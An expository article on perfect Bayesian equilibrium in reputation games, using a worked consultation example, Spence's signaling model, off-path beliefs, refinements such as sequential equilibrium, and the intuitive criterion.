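# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in reputation games: when the public's inference depends on the agent's own strategy

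## What is a reputation game, and why does the public's inference depend on the agent's strategy?

A reputation game is a model in which one person, the agent, acts, other people, the public, draw a conclusion about her from the action, and their conclusion affects how well she does. The agent knows something about herself that the public does not, most often how able she is. The public sees only what she does. Economists have used such games to study hiring, price wars, venture capital and the reluctance of experts to ask for advice.

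An action in a reputation game has no fixed meaning. Asking a colleague for help looks like weakness in an office where only weak people ask, but like ordinary prudence in one where everybody does. Observers therefore need some idea of who asks before they can learn anything from a request. But people decide whether to ask partly based on how it will look. A theorist has to work out the behaviour and the beliefs together, and the standard tool for this is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a combination of strategies and beliefs in which the strategies are optimal given the beliefs and the beliefs are consistent with the strategies.

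In *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2018) measured this effect in an experiment where people could seek information from others. Low-ability participants were 55% less likely to seek information when the need for it was correlated with cognitive ability, so that asking hinted at the asker's ability.

### Where the theory came from

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, supplied the way of describing what players do not know about each other. A player who is unsure of her rival's aims has to guess at them, then guess what the rival guesses about hers, and so on without end. Harsanyi cut the regress short by supposing that chance draws each player from a population of possible "types", that each player learns only her own type, and that everybody knows the odds of the draw. Spence (1973),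 in *Job Market Signaling*, analysed employers who cannot observe productivity before they hire and who look at education instead. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which goes back to a version of 1982, dealt with career concerns, the pull that future prospects exert on a manager's present conduct. Manager and market there start out equally unsure of the manager's talent, whereas in most reputation games the agent knows her type. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, later corrected some of the mathematics; the results stayed qualitatively the same.)

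Reputation entered formal theory through a puzzle about chain stores. Reinhard Selten had shown that a store facing a known, finite number of potential competitors in sequence should never start a price war. It has no reason to fight the last one, so it has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found that this argument fails if competitors are even slightly unsure what kind of store they face, because the store may then fight early rivals to keep later ones unsure. Milgrom and Roberts define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about his unknown characteristics and use to predict his behaviour, so a reputation is a probability that other people assign to those characteristics.

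### The parts of the game

The agent's type is her private characteristic. In the simplest case, she is either able (H) or less able (L). Before she acts, the public assigns a prior probability p to her being able. Her strategy gives the probability that each type takes each action. It covers both types, even though she is only one of them, because the public does not know her type and must consider what either type would have done.

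A member of the public whose response matters to the agent, such as an employer who sets her wage, is an evaluator. After seeing the action, the evaluator revises the prior into a new probability, the posterior, by Bayes' rule. Write h(a) for the probability that an able agent takes action a, and l(a) for the probability that a less able agent takes it. Then

probability that she is able, given a = p × h(a) / [p × h(a) + (1 − p) × l(a)].

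The numerator counts the able agents who take the action and the denominator counts everyone who takes it, so the posterior is just the able share of those who act in this way. (If nobody takes the action the formula asks for zero divided by zero, and the evaluator has to form a belief by other means.)

The evaluator knows p but does not observe h(a) and l(a), because he sees only one action by one agent. He has to assume values for them, and this assumption about the agent's strategy is his conjecture. The conjecture yields a posterior for every action that some type might take. The belief function, written μ, assigns a belief to every possible action, including any that no type is supposed to take.

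The agent cares about the direct benefit of her action, the quality gain g, and about the evaluator's belief after it. Her payoff is g + λμ(a), where the reputation weight λ is the value to her, in units of quality, of moving that belief from 0 to 1. Wages are one reason for the payoff to take this form. In Spence's market, an employer pays each applicant the output he expects from her. If some workers produce 1 and others 2, and the employer thinks a worker produces 2 with probability μ, he pays her 1 + μ, so her pay rises by the same amount as his belief.

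### The consultation example

Catonini and Stepanov (2016), in *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, study a decision-maker who can ask advisers for information. They show that a very strong concern for her own reputation destroys her incentive to ask. The advisers also care about their reputations, which complicates the model, but a simpler version with one honest adviser is enough to show what determines the public's inference from her action.

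Half of all agents are able, so p = 1/2. Each agent has a piece of work to do and may consult an adviser first. Consulting raises the quality of the work by 1 for an able agent and by 3 for a less able one, who has more to learn. The evaluator sees whether the agent consulted but not the quality of her work. An agent who consults receives her quality gain plus λ times the evaluator's probability that she is able, given that she consulted. An agent who does not consult receives only λ times the evaluator's probability that she is able, given that she did not consult.

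How much should "did not consult" impress the evaluator? Picture 600 agents, 300 of each type.

| What the evaluator supposes | Able agents who do not consult | Less able agents who do not consult | Probability of being able, given "did not consult" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody consults | 300 | 300 | 1/2 |
| Every less able agent consults, and no able agent does | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| Two thirds of the less able consult, and no able agent does | 300 | 100 | 3/4 |

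Every row has the same population and the same act, working alone. If nobody consults, everyone works alone, so the evaluator learns nothing from the act. If all the less able consult, working alone proves ability. If a third of the less able also work alone, the act is good evidence of ability but not proof.

The same is true of price wars. In a numerical example from Kreps and Wilson, competitors initially believe there is a one-in-ten chance that the store gains from fighting. In the early markets, the store would fight an entrant whether or not it gained, so a fight would leave that probability at one in ten. Four markets from the end, a store that loses by fighting would fight only seven times in nine, so a fight raises the probability to one in eight.

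### Why the best action and the inference depend on each other

So far we have assumed the conjectures without justifying them. To see which of them could be true, set λ = 4, so that the step from "certainly less able" to "certainly able" is worth four units of quality.

Suppose the evaluator believes that every less able agent consults and no able agent does. Working alone then earns full credit, worth 4, and consulting earns none. A less able agent gets 3 from consulting and 4 from working alone, so she works alone. The other less able agents reason the same way, so the evaluator's belief is false.

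Suppose instead that the evaluator believes nobody consults. Working alone then leads to a belief of 1/2, which is worth 2 to the agent. Bayes' rule doesn't determine his belief after a consultation, because he expects none, so assume he would take one as a sure sign of low ability. A less able agent gets 3 from consulting and 2 from working alone, and so consults. The evaluator's conjecture is therefore false again, and correcting it leads back to the previous one.

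The belief that two thirds of the less able consult does better. Working alone is then worth 4 × 3/4 = 3, exactly what a less able agent gains by consulting. She has no reason to prefer either course, and the conjecture can be true. (The able agent stands to gain only 1 from consulting, which never makes up for the loss of reputation at any of these beliefs.)

The agent's best action depends on what the public infers from it, and that inference depends on which types take the action. Spence described the same circularity as a feedback loop in a labour market. Employers' beliefs about education determine the wages they offer, the wages determine how much education people acquire, and employers revise their beliefs after hiring, when they learn how productive their recruits are. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that this new information does not contradict. Spence noted that it is a fixed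 point in the mathematical sense, because the loop leaves those beliefs unchanged.

In his example, y units of education cost a worker of productivity 1 the amount y and a worker of productivity 2 only y/2, and education adds nothing to output. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least t units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers get no education if 2 − t is below 1, and more productive workers get t units if 2 − t/2 is above 1. Any threshold t between 1 and 2 therefore confirms the employers' beliefs. A worker with 1.5 units earns the high wage if employers use a threshold of 1.4 and the low wage if they use 1.6.

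The feedback loop also gives a reason to think that conjectures will be roughly right, because an employer who hires year after year sees his mistakes. This reason is weaker when an evaluator meets one agent once and never learns how able she was. Most of the theory assumes that the public understands the agent's strategy, and experiments are needed to test how well that assumption describes people.

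### How a test with fixed accuracy differs

Suppose instead that the agents take a written examination, which 90% of able agents and 30% of less able agents pass. Of the 600 agents, 270 able and 90 less able ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that an agent is able to 270/360, or 3/4. This is the same figure as in the last row of the table, and the evaluator reaches it by the same rule. But here he can look up the pass rates and doesn't have to solve for them and his inference together. If he misjudges the rates, he misreads the result but doesn't change the rates, because no agent chooses whether to pass by considering what a pass will suggest.

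Spence made a related distinction between "indices", observable characteristics that a person cannot alter, and "signals", which she can. The distinction is less clean in practice, because an unalterable trait can acquire consequences purely through what employers expect of people who have it. In one of his examples, men and women are equally productive and have the same education costs, so an employer can learn nothing about productivity from sex alone. Yet employers may have settled on a threshold of 1.1 units of education for men and 1.9 for women, and both thresholds are self-confirming. A man with 1.5 units would then earn 2 and a woman with 1.5 units would earn 1, because employers expect productive women to get more education than productive men.

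More accurate evidence can only help an evaluator who is free to ignore it, provided the agent can't tamper with it. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) shows that this fails when the agent can. In its model, an investor watches a startup's performance reports and decides when to pull out, and a startup with poor prospects can inflate the reports at a cost. As the reports become less noisy, honest figures would expose a poor startup faster, so it inflates them more. The investor foresees this and discounts them. If she has frequent enough chances to withdraw, then in the limit of perfectly precise reports she does no better than she would with no reports.

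### Why a secret deviation leaves the belief function alone

The public's inference rests on the evaluator's conjecture about the agent's strategy, because he sees her action but not her plans. This conjecture determines in advance what he will infer from each action. If the agent deviates, meaning she departs from what he expects of her, she changes which action he sees. She does not change what he would infer from each action unless the public finds out that her strategy has changed.

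The distinction can reverse a decision. Suppose again that λ = 4 and the evaluator believes that all less able agents consult. If a less able agent works alone, he will be certain that she is able, and she will get 4. He will be mistaken, but nothing in the game prevents this. Consulting is worth only 3, so she should work alone. She would wrongly choose to consult if she reasoned that her working alone meant that all less able agents did the same, since the evaluator's belief would then be 1/2 and working alone would be worth only 2. That reasoning would be correct in a different game, where she could publicly commit to a strategy.

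Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, states the general rule that players update their beliefs assuming that the others follow their equilibrium strategies, and that no player chooses her own beliefs. The agent therefore takes the belief function as given, much as a small trader takes a market price as given, even though the function must match the behaviour of agents like her.

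The startup model makes the separation visible in a formula. Let q be the investor's probability that the startup is a poor one, s the ratio of signal to noise in the reports, c the intensity of inflation that she conjectures, and d the intensity that a poor startup really chooses. Both intensities run from 0, no inflation, to 1, at which a poor startup's reports look exactly like a good one's. When the startup is poor, Ekmekci and colleagues find that q drifts at the rate

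s² × (1 − c) × [1 − d − q(1 − c)] × q(1 − q).

The conjecture c determines how strongly the investor reacts to the reports and what she considers normal. The startup's actual choice d matters only through its effect on the reports. If c and d are equal and below 1, the rate is positive and the investor gradually learns the truth. If the startup secretly inflates fully while she conjectures less, the bracket becomes −q(1 − c), and her confidence in the company grows even though it deserves less.

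The formula also shows why some conjectures cannot hold in equilibrium. If the investor expects full inflation, c = 1, the expression is zero, so no report changes her belief. A poor startup would then bear the cost of inflating its reports and gain nothing, so it chooses d = 0, the opposite of what she expected.

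## What makes strategies and beliefs a perfect Bayesian equilibrium?

In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the agent's strategy must be optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategy. In *Perception Games and Privacy*, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2014) state these conditions for a game with finitely many types and actions, in which an observer only watches the agent and forms a belief.

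### The two conditions

The agent's payoff is a general function u(t, a, m), where t is her type, a is her action, and m is the public's probability, after seeing the action, that she is able. With more than two types, m becomes a list of probabilities, one for each type. In the consultation example, u(t, a, m) is the quality gain of type t from action a, plus λm.

The condition on the strategy is that if type t takes action a with positive probability, then

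u(t, a, μ(a)) ≥ u(t, a′, μ(a′)) for every other action a′.

The left side is her payoff from a, given the belief that follows a, and the right side is her payoff from a′, given the belief that would follow a′. A type who randomises between two actions must get the same payoff from both, since otherwise she would drop the worse one.

The condition on beliefs applies to every on-path action, that is, every action with p × h(a) + (1 − p) × l(a) above zero:

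μ(a) = p × h(a) / [p × h(a) + (1 − p) × l(a)].

Here h(a) and l(a) come from the agent's actual strategy, so the evaluator's conjecture must be correct. This basic definition permits any belief after an action that nobody takes, though stricter equilibrium concepts rule some out.

One type's behaviour affects what the public infers from another type's action. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky describe this effect as an externality among types. Because of it, the theorist cannot solve each type's problem separately.

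The strategy must also be optimal for each type after she has learned her type. In Gradwohl and Smorodinsky's main example, Alice is left-wing or right-wing with equal probability and reads one of two political blogs. The blog that matches her views is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. She also dislikes others knowing her views, and loses 2 × |m − 1/2|, where m is the probability an observer assigns to her being left-wing. This loss is 1 if the observer is certain of her views and 0 if he has learned nothing.

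If Alice always reads the matching blog, she gives herself away and ends up with 1 − 1 = 0. This is an equilibrium, because switching blogs would leave the observer equally certain (and wrong) and would bring her −1. She would do better to toss a coin whatever her views, which would tell him nothing and give her 1/2 on average. But the coin toss is not an equilibrium. Once the observer expects it, neither blog gives her away, so Alice will simply read the one she likes. (There are two more equilibria, in which both types read the same blog and the observer would treat the other blog as proof of the views it matches.)

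### Checking a candidate

To check a proposed equilibrium, one derives the beliefs from the strategy, holds those beliefs fixed, and compares the actions open to each type. In the consultation example with λ = 2, if the less able consult and the able do not, Bayes' rule gives μ(consult) = 0 and μ(work alone) = 1.

| Type and reputation weight | Payoff from consulting | Payoff from working alone |
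|---|---|---|
| Less able, λ = 2 | 3 + 2 × 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Able, λ = 2 | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Less able, λ = 4 | 3 + 4 × 0 = 3 | 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Able, λ = 4 | 1 + 4 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 |

The candidate requires a less able agent to prefer consulting and an able agent to prefer working alone. Both do at λ = 2, so the candidate is an equilibrium there. At λ = 4 the able agent still prefers to work alone, but as we saw earlier, the less able agent now does too, and that alone rules the candidate out.

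Checking whether a candidate strategy is part of an equilibrium never uses beliefs derived from any other strategy. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) observes that, in a much wider class of games, only the beliefs that match the candidate matter when testing it, even where payoffs are defined for every conceivable belief.

More than one set of strategies and beliefs can pass the check. At λ = 2, suppose instead that everybody consults. Consulting now leaves the evaluator's belief at 1/2, which gives a less able agent 3 + 1 = 4 and an able agent 1 + 1 = 2. Working alone would give either of them at most 2, even if the evaluator took it as proof of ability. So this is also an equilibrium, with twice as many consultations as the first.

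### Equilibrium as a fixed point

The same definition can be written as a loop. A strategy s yields a belief function μ, and μ yields a set of best replies, R(μ), which contains every strategy that is optimal for both types given those beliefs. An equilibrium is a strategy that belongs to the set it generates:

s → μ → R(μ), with s in R(μ).

R(μ) is a set because an indifferent type has many best replies. (If the strategy leaves some action unused, several belief functions may also be consistent with it, and s needs to be a best reply to just one of them.)

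In the consultation example, suppose all able agents work alone. The loop then reduces to a single number, the share c of less able agents who consult. For every able agent who works alone, 1 − c less able agents do the same, so μ(work alone) = 1/(2 − c). If consulting marks an agent as less able, a less able agent wants to consult when 3 > λ/(2 − c).

With λ = 2, the right side is never above 2, so the best reply to any c is c = 1, and c = 1 is the only fixed point. With λ = 4, the best reply to any c below 2/3 is c = 1, and the best reply to any c above 2/3 is c = 0. At 2/3 less able agents are indifferent, as before, so every value of c is a best reply, including 2/3 itself, which is therefore the fixed point.

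The loop tests for an equilibrium but does not describe how people reach one. At λ = 4, less able agents would never settle at two thirds if they all kept switching to their best reply at the same time.

A share of two thirds can describe a population in which some less able agents ask for help and others don't, so no agent has to choose at random. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) offers another reading, in which each player makes a definite choice and the probabilities describe what the other players believe about it.

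### When an evaluator acts on his belief

So far the belief has entered the agent's payoff directly. When an evaluator acts on the belief, for instance by setting a wage, he is a second player with his own payoff, and the definition needs another condition. *Deception by Design* (2015), which applies such games to computer network defence, states the usual condition that, after each message, the receiver's response must maximise his expected payoff given his belief about the sender.

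A simple payoff for the evaluator brings back the original model. Let θ be 1 if the agent is able and 0 if she is not, and suppose that the evaluator chooses a number r and loses (θ − r)². If he believes that she is able with probability m, his expected loss is

m(1 − r)² + (1 − m)r² = (r − m)² + m(1 − m).

He cannot affect the last term, so he does best to set r = m, the posterior mean of θ, which here is the probability that she is able. An agent who receives g + λr therefore receives g + λμ(a).

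*Perfect* means that players must choose optimally at every point in the game, including points they do not expect to reach. Suppose that λ = 4 and the evaluator threatens to respond to any consultation with r = −1/4. Consulting would then give a less able agent 3 − 1 = 2. If nobody consults, working alone also gives her 4 × 1/2 = 2, so she has no reason to consult. The evaluator never has to carry out his threat, and neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. They are not part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because no belief about the agent would make −1/4 the evaluator's best response to a consultation.

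An experimenter can create this kind of evaluator by paying for accuracy. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), a sender reports on the state of the world and may gain if the receiver thinks she is telling the truth. The receiver rates the probability that she is, and he is paid so that he does best by reporting his true belief.

### When the agent cares about the belief itself

People also care what others think of them even when it has no further consequences for them. The observer can then be passive, because the observer's belief directly affects the agent's payoff. Games in which payoffs depend on what players believe, as well as on what they do, are called psychological games. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced the general framework. For games with simultaneous moves, *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman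 and colleagues, 2024) restates the framework's equilibrium as requiring that the players' beliefs match the strategies and that each strategy be a best reply given those beliefs.

Such games can behave in ways that ordinary ones cannot. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020), a survey published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2022, quotes the opening example of the 1989 paper. One player sends another either flowers or chocolates, and she enjoys surprising him. If he expects flowers, she sends chocolates, and vice versa, so the only equilibrium has her send each with probability 1/2. An ordinary finite game with one active player always has an equilibrium in which she makes a definite choice, so no assignment of payoffs to the two gifts could make randomizing the only equilibrium.

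In that example, the recipient starts the game with beliefs about what somebody will do. A reputation is instead a belief about what the agent is like, which the public forms after she acts. The 1989 framework cannot account for reputation because it lets payoffs depend only on initial beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 paper removed this restriction and extended the theory to players with private characteristics. In their survey, the payoff of a person who wants others to think him good has three parts: his material gain, his satisfaction from good deeds, and a weight times the observer's estimate of how much he cares about good deeds. The last part has the same form as λμ(a).

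When the agent cares about the observer's belief itself, what the observer sees matters even though he never acts. The survey illustrates this with a model by Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018). Someone rolls a die in private and receives the number he reports, except that a six pays nothing. He dislikes being thought a cheat, so his payoff falls by k times the amount the audience expects he exaggerated. Suppose k is above 2. If the audience expected honesty, a report of five would arouse no suspicion, so he would always claim five. If the audience expected everyone to claim five, it would infer an average exaggeration of 2.5 from that report, and he would do better to report a six and take nothing. In equilibrium, there is therefore some lying, but not everyone claims five. If the audience could see the die, anyone with k above 1 would report honestly.

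### When the two formulations agree, and when an equilibrium exists

An active observer can often replace a passive one without changing the predictions. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky pay the observer to forecast the agent's type under a proper scoring rule, such as squared-error loss, which makes it best for him to report his true probabilities. If the agent cares about the forecast exactly as she cared about the belief, the equilibria of the two games correspond. However, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky allow different types to expect different beliefs after an off-path action, which would require a separate observer for each type. We use a single belief function here, so one observer is enough.

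In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept the equivalence as long as the agent believes that the observer is rational, but they object to using it as a reason to do without psychological games. If the observer is passive, a model in which he makes forecasts for money misdescribes the situation. This objection is fair as a matter of interpretation, but it does not affect the calculations.

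The correspondence can fail when the evaluator has only a few possible responses. Suppose he gains from keeping an agent if the probability that she is able is above 3/4, loses if it is below 3/4, and is indifferent at 3/4. Keeping her job is worth 4 to the agent. Suppose consulting now lowers an able agent's payoff by 1 because it takes time, but still raises a less able agent's payoff by 3.

The agent's payoff from her job is 0 when the evaluator's belief that she is able is below 3/4, and 4 when it is 3/4 or higher. If working alone saves her job, a less able agent works alone, because 4 is more than 3. All the other agents do the same, so the belief after working alone falls to 1/2 and they lose their jobs. If working alone doesn't save her job, a less able agent consults. Then only able agents work alone, and the evaluator would keep them. (Able agents would consult only to save their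 jobs, but the less able would all consult too, so consulting wouldn't save those jobs.) So there is no equilibrium, and changing the payoff at exactly 3/4 to 0 would not produce one.

With a real evaluator there is an equilibrium, because he can randomise when he is indifferent between keeping an agent and not. Two thirds of the less able agents consult, so his belief that an agent who works alone is able is exactly 3/4, which makes him indifferent. He keeps three quarters of the agents who work alone. Working alone is therefore worth 4 × 3/4 = 3, which makes less able agents indifferent between working alone and consulting.

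This is why the existence theorems assume continuity, which means that a small change in beliefs never makes a payoff jump. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many types and actions and the payoff is continuous in the belief, and they give an example showing that the result fails without continuity. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) prove that finite games with several active players have a sequential equilibrium if payoffs are continuous. Sequential equilibrium is a stricter concept, in which beliefs must be limits of those derived from strategies that give every action positive probability. Their version also assumes that players are right about one another's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs, at every level.

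The proof depends on treating beliefs and strategies together. It starts from games in which players make every possible move by mistake with some small probability, then lets that probability go to zero. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti had also studied small mistakes and found games with continuous payoffs in which no equilibrium survived them. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg, the results differ because the earlier analysis disturbed the strategies but left the beliefs unchanged.

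### When the public also sees how things turned out

An evaluator often learns something about the result of an action as well as the action itself. Let f(y | t, a) be the probability of outcome y when type t takes action a, and suppose that everyone knows these probabilities. The belief then depends on both the action and the outcome:

μ(a, y) = p × h(a) × f(y | H, a) / [p × h(a) × f(y | H, a) + (1 − p) × l(a) × f(y | L, a)].

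*Phishing for Phools in the Internet of Things* (2017) uses a rule of this kind for people who receive a possibly deceptive message together with evidence from a detector. They combine the prior, the known characteristics of the detector and the sender's strategy, which is the only one of the three that has to be solved for.

The agent acts before she knows the outcome, so the optimality condition now compares expected payoffs. For type t, the expected payoff from action a is her quality gain plus λ times the average of μ(a, y) over outcomes y, weighted by f(y | t, a). The two types can therefore expect different reputations from the same action, which was impossible when the public saw only the action.

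In the original consultation example with λ = 4, two thirds of the less able agents consult, so 300 able and 100 less able agents out of 600 work alone. Suppose the evaluator now sees whether work done alone succeeds, which it does for 90% of able agents and 30% of less able ones. There are 300 successes, 270 of them by able agents, and 100 failures, 30 of them by able agents. The evaluator's belief that an agent is able is therefore 0.9 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. An agent who works alone can expect an average belief of 0.84 if she is able and 0.48 if she is less able. Working alone is then worth 4 × 0.48 = 1.92 to a less able agent, less than the 3 she gains by consulting, so the old equilibrium no longer holds. Less able agents become indifferent again when about 92% of them consult.

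The share of less able agents who consult stays below 100%. If they all consulted, the evaluator would be sure that anyone working alone was able and would blame any failure on bad luck. A less able agent could then work alone, fail, and still be judged able.

Sometimes the evaluator sees the outcome but not the action. He then averages over the actions each type might have taken, so a sum over actions replaces the single action a in the formula. If every action can lead to every outcome, then every outcome has positive probability, and Bayes' rule always determines his belief.

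## What may the public believe after an action it did not expect?

Suppose an evaluator expects every agent to consult, able or not, but meets one who worked alone. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, as it does after any action that no agent is expected to take, so the evaluator cannot use it to infer whether this agent is able.

The evaluator's belief after "did not consult", m, still matters because it determines whether any agent would want to work alone. Let λ = 4. Consulting leaves his belief at 1/2, so it is worth 1 + 2 = 3 to an able agent and 3 + 2 = 5 to a less able one. Working alone is worth 4m to either. If m is at most 0.75, no agent gains by working alone, so the equilibrium holds. If m were 0.8, able agents would work alone, and this would no longer be an equilibrium.

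In Rasmusen's example, an incumbent firm faces a possible entrant. The incumbent earns 50 if it accommodates the entrant. If it fights, it earns 60 against a weak entrant and 0 against a strong one, and half of all potential entrants are weak. In one equilibrium nobody enters, because the incumbent would believe any entrant was weak with probability 0.9 and would fight, earning 54 on average. The belief does not violate Bayes' rule, though there is no particular reason to think that weak firms would enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. If the incumbent kept its prior of 1/2, fighting would bring only 30 on average, so it would accommodate and everybody would enter. Rasmusen calls keeping the prior after a surprise "passive conjectures". In the consultation example, passive conjectures set m = 1/2, and everybody goes on consulting.

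### How consistent must the beliefs be?

The basic definition, which leaves the evaluator free after any surprise, also goes by the name of weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In games with several stages it permits some odd beliefs. Suppose that an agent has two projects and that the evaluator expects both types to consult on the first. She works alone, and he settles on a belief of 0.6. He also thinks that, after such a start, every able agent would work alone on the second project and half of the less able would. She works alone again. The obvious next step is to apply Bayes' rule to his new belief:

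0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2) = 0.75.

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not require this step. The whole history had probability zero from the start, so he may even conclude that her second solo effort proves she is less able.

Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, remark that the weak concept rules out little more than Nash equilibrium does. Theorists still use it where surprises are rare. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, adopt a version of it for a model in which voters judge politicians by their performance. In that model, good politicians always work, and work can produce any level of performance, so no performance record has probability zero.

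Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium*, set stricter conditions, the best known of which apply to finite games where players' types are independent and everyone sees every action. As Watson (2025) summarises them in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, players must keep using Bayes' rule wherever it applies after an unexpected action, which gives the 0.75 above. They must also continue to treat different players' types as independent, and may update their beliefs about a player based only on that player's own actions.

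This last condition follows from the rule that a player cannot signal what she does not know. Ann knows nothing about Ben's ability, so if she unexpectedly works alone, the evaluator may revise his opinion of her however he likes, but he may not revise his opinion of Ben. The rule also applies to an agent who knows no more about her own talent than everyone else does, like the manager in Holmström's model of career concerns. Her unexpected choice cannot reveal her talent, so by itself it should not change the public's belief about it.

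Many games fall outside the class that Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions cover. In one of Watson's examples, a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender, who does not know the state, chooses a test of it, and a receiver sees the test and its result. The receiver gets 0 if she does nothing. If she acts, she gets 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender always wants her to act. His best test is always positive in state 1 and positive half the time in state 0. A positive result then makes state 1 twice as likely as state 0, which is just enough for the receiver to act, and she acts three times out of four.

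Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows a different outcome, in which the sender picks a fully accurate test and the receiver acts only half the time. If the sender chose the other test and it came out positive, the receiver would conclude that the state was certainly 0. She would treat the choice of test as evidence about the state, even though the sender had never observed it.

Watson's remedy, plain consistency, rules this out. Suppose a player regards two parts of a game as independent and then learns something about each of them separately. She must still use Bayes' rule in one part after a surprise in the other. In the example, the choice of test is a surprise, but the state and the test's known accuracy are not, so the receiver must still believe in state 1 with probability 2/3 after a positive result. Plain consistency also works when there are infinitely many actions, where sequential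 equilibrium has no standard definition. Watson sees a practical need for it because, of ten articles on such games in the five leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023, one did not formally define its equilibrium concept and seven did not analyse a fully specified game.

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium imposes the strictest condition. Its beliefs must be limits of those that Bayes' rule gives when players take every action with some small probability. These small mistakes are called "trembles", and trembles at different decisions are independent. Manea (2010) points out in his MIT lecture notes, *14.126 Game Theory*, that a player who cannot tell two situations apart is equally likely to tremble in either, so her mistake cannot reveal which one she was in. The rule against signalling what one does not know therefore follows from trembles, as do the other conditions above, including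 plain consistency.

The concepts between the two extremes cannot all be ranked by strictness. Merotto and Wolitzky propose one that is looser than Fudenberg and Tirole's, and show that Watson's neither implies it nor follows from it. They also question whether trembles should be independent. In their example, each of three firms earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2 if it invests, and nothing otherwise. Firms A and B decide at the same time, and C sees only B's decision before making its own. All three invest in equilibrium. If B unexpectedly does not invest, sequential equilibrium requires C to keep believing that A invested, so C expects 2 − 3/2 = 1/2 from investing and still invests. But C might reasonably suspect that bad news had reached both A and B. If it thinks A has probably stayed out too, it should not invest.

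Merotto and Wolitzky's concept allows C to have this suspicion. They interpret the concept as a ranked list of theories about how people play. Players begin with the equilibrium, move to the next theory when they see something the current one rules out, and apply Bayes' rule within whichever theory they hold.

Manea mentions another complaint about trembles, that they make all observers draw the same conclusion from a surprise. It is not obvious why people should all explain an action the same way when it was never meant to happen. Manea replies that equilibrium analysis already assumes that players agree about one another's strategies, so assuming that they agree about surprises is in the same spirit.

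### Why trembles settle nothing in the consultation example

None of these requirements restricts m. To support any belief m strictly between 0 and 1, let able agents work alone by mistake with probability mε and less able agents with probability (1 − m)ε, where ε is small. The two types are equally common, so the evaluator's belief after "did not consult" is

mε / [mε + (1 − m)ε] = m,

however small ε becomes. For a belief of 0, let able agents slip with probability ε² and less able ones with probability ε. The belief is then ε/(1 + ε), which goes to 0. Exchanging the two rates gives a belief of 1.

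The agent knows her own type, so able and less able agents decide separately, and their error rates need not be related. The consistency concepts differ only when a belief after a surprise must fit with something else, such as an earlier belief or the limits of what the agent knew. A game with one informed agent who moves once has no such constraint, so the concepts agree.

In longer games, the choice of equilibrium concept can change payoffs as well as beliefs. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, study when players can rely on a summary of what they know. They identify a kind of summary that preserves every payoff attainable in a sequential equilibrium but can lose some of those attainable under weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They report a similar loss for an earlier version of Watson's concept.

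### Who would gain from deviating?

Theorists have narrowed the beliefs allowed in one-shot games by asking who would have a motive to take the unexpected action. A standard example is the beer-quiche game, in which a bully watches a man order breakfast. Nine men in ten are surly and prefer beer, and the tenth is a wimp who prefers quiche. A man gains 1 from his favourite breakfast and loses 2 if the bully fights him, and the bully wants to fight only wimps. In one equilibrium everybody orders quiche, because the bully would believe that anyone who ordered beer was a wimp with probability at least 1/2, and would fight him. This is a sequential equilibrium, but the bully's belief is strange, because a wimp who eats quiche in peace already has his best possible outcome and could only lose by ordering beer.

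Cho and Kreps turned this observation into the intuitive criterion in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). According to a teaching handout, *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), an equilibrium fails the criterion if some type would gain from a deviation that convinced everyone of her true type, and no other type could gain from the same deviation, whatever the public believed.

We can now apply the test to the equilibrium in which everybody consults. An able agent gives up 1 by working alone, and a less able agent gives up 3. Working alone changes the evaluator's belief from 1/2 to m, so an able agent gains if m is above 1/2 + 1/λ, and a less able agent gains if m is above 1/2 + 3/λ.

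| Reputation weight | Able agents gain if m is above | Less able agents gain if m is above | What happens to the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 1 (impossible) | 2 (impossible) | It stands whatever the evaluator would believe |
| λ = 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 (impossible) | It fails the intuitive criterion |
| λ = 8 | 0.625 | 0.875 | It passes the intuitive criterion but fails D1 |

At λ = 4, a less able agent gets 5 in the equilibrium and could get at most 4 by working alone. The evaluator should therefore believe that anyone who works alone is able. But then an able agent would get 4 by working alone, which is more than the 3 she gets in the equilibrium, so she works alone and the equilibrium fails.

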